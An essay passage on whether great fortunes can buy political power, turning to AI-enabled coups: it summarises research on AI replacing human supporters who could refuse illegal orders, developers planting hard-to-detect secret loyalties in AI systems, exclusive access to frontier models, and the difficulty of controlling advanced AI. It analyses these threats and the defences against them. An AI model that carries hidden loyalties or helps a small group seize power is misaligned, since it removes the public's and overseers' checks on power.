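A permanent organisation would address some of the weaknesses of campaign spending. An endowment of $10 billion that earned 4 percent a year would provide $800 million for every two-year election cycle, almost twice what Musk spent in 2026, without spending the principal. The organisation could recruit candidates for minor offices, keep persuading people after earlier messages had worn off and build the long relationships that make political promises more reliable. Musk's America PAC did some of this in Texas, where Mesa reports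 that Republicans depended on its field campaign to get their voters out. A party in that position has to worry about the donor leaving, even though the field campaign didn't prevent Paxton's defeat.

The rich can also outbid the state for staff. Most federal salaries stop below about $200,000. If a new AI regulator employed 1,000 specialists, a company could offer each of them $1 million a year, for a total of $1 billion a year. The regulator would lose much of its ability to check what companies told it, whatever its legal powers, although it could raise pay or hire other people, and some staff would refuse the offer.

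No private fortune could replace the state as a whole. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a trillion dollars would fund it for about 52 days.

### Power without supporters

In all these cases, a rich person depends on people who can refuse. Voters can choose someone else, officials can break their promises and employees can quit. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could remove much of this dependence. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress within a decade, while political institutions continue to work at their usual pace.

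Their central point is that even dictators now need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and the supporters can turn against them. Drones, robots and AI administrators built to obey one person would not. An arithmetic example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plan to seize power needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

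0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance is 90 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but plots that need fewer people are much harder to stop from within.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect wealth to become more concentrated. If AI does most of the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and other people will find it hard to gain influence by working. Small leads could also grow. Suppose a company doubles in size in four years, then again in two years, then again in one. A rival on the same path but a year behind is 16 percent smaller after the leader's first doubling and 50 percent smaller after the third. The leader could use its advantage to secure scarce minerals or sites for power generation before others see their value.

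Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group might take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and identify three dangers:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them, so nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.
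- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A government might then install a system that served someone else.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, leaving everyone else without an equally good defence.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Of these, only building a private force clearly requires a fortune.

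Control over AI therefore matters more than wealth in this argument. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. A president of modest means who commanded an automated army would be far more dangerous than a trillionaire who made his money in property. The trillionaires to worry about are those who also run AI companies, because they could have money, computing power and control over how the systems behave.

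If the argument is right, losing elections would not stop such a person. The kind of pressure that OpenAI's staff put on Brockman would not stop them either, because a company that can replace its staff with AI depends less on their approval.

### Could governments act first?

One reply is that a fortune depends on a state that enforces property rights. A government can tax it, regulate the companies behind it or break them up long before the owner has an army. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, who had been funding opposition parties, and the state later took over most of his oil company. A democracy moves more slowly because it has to follow its own laws, but it also has police, courts and soldiers that no billionaire can match today.

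Breaking up an AI company could prevent exclusive access to its best systems while leaving its owner just as wealthy. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept shares in the successor companies and became richer as they rose in value. A tax would shrink the owner's fortune but might leave them in control of the company. Rules on who can command military AI, and inspections for hidden loyalties, address the danger of a coup more directly than a breakup or a tax.

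Rival companies are another obstacle. If several have similar AI, a plotter would face defenders with systems about as good as his own. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preserving this balance by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties have access to frontier AI. This protection would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, which the growth example suggests is possible.

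Building a private army also takes factories, materials and land, and people would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could happen faster and less visibly than that suggests. They calculate that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. But even if the drones were easy to store, somebody would have to develop and manufacture billions of them without a government finding out.

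A would-be ruler also has to trust his AI completely, since he has got rid of the people who could have checked it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that there is no widely accepted method for controlling advanced AI. That might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway and lose control of the system.

The reply that governments can act first therefore depends on when they act. They have the advantage as long as they don't rely on one company's AI to run their armies and offices. They could lose it quickly if progress is as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. AI companies can also spend money to stop the necessary laws from passing. Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one, so this spending might delay the laws by a few years even if it could never buy a national election.
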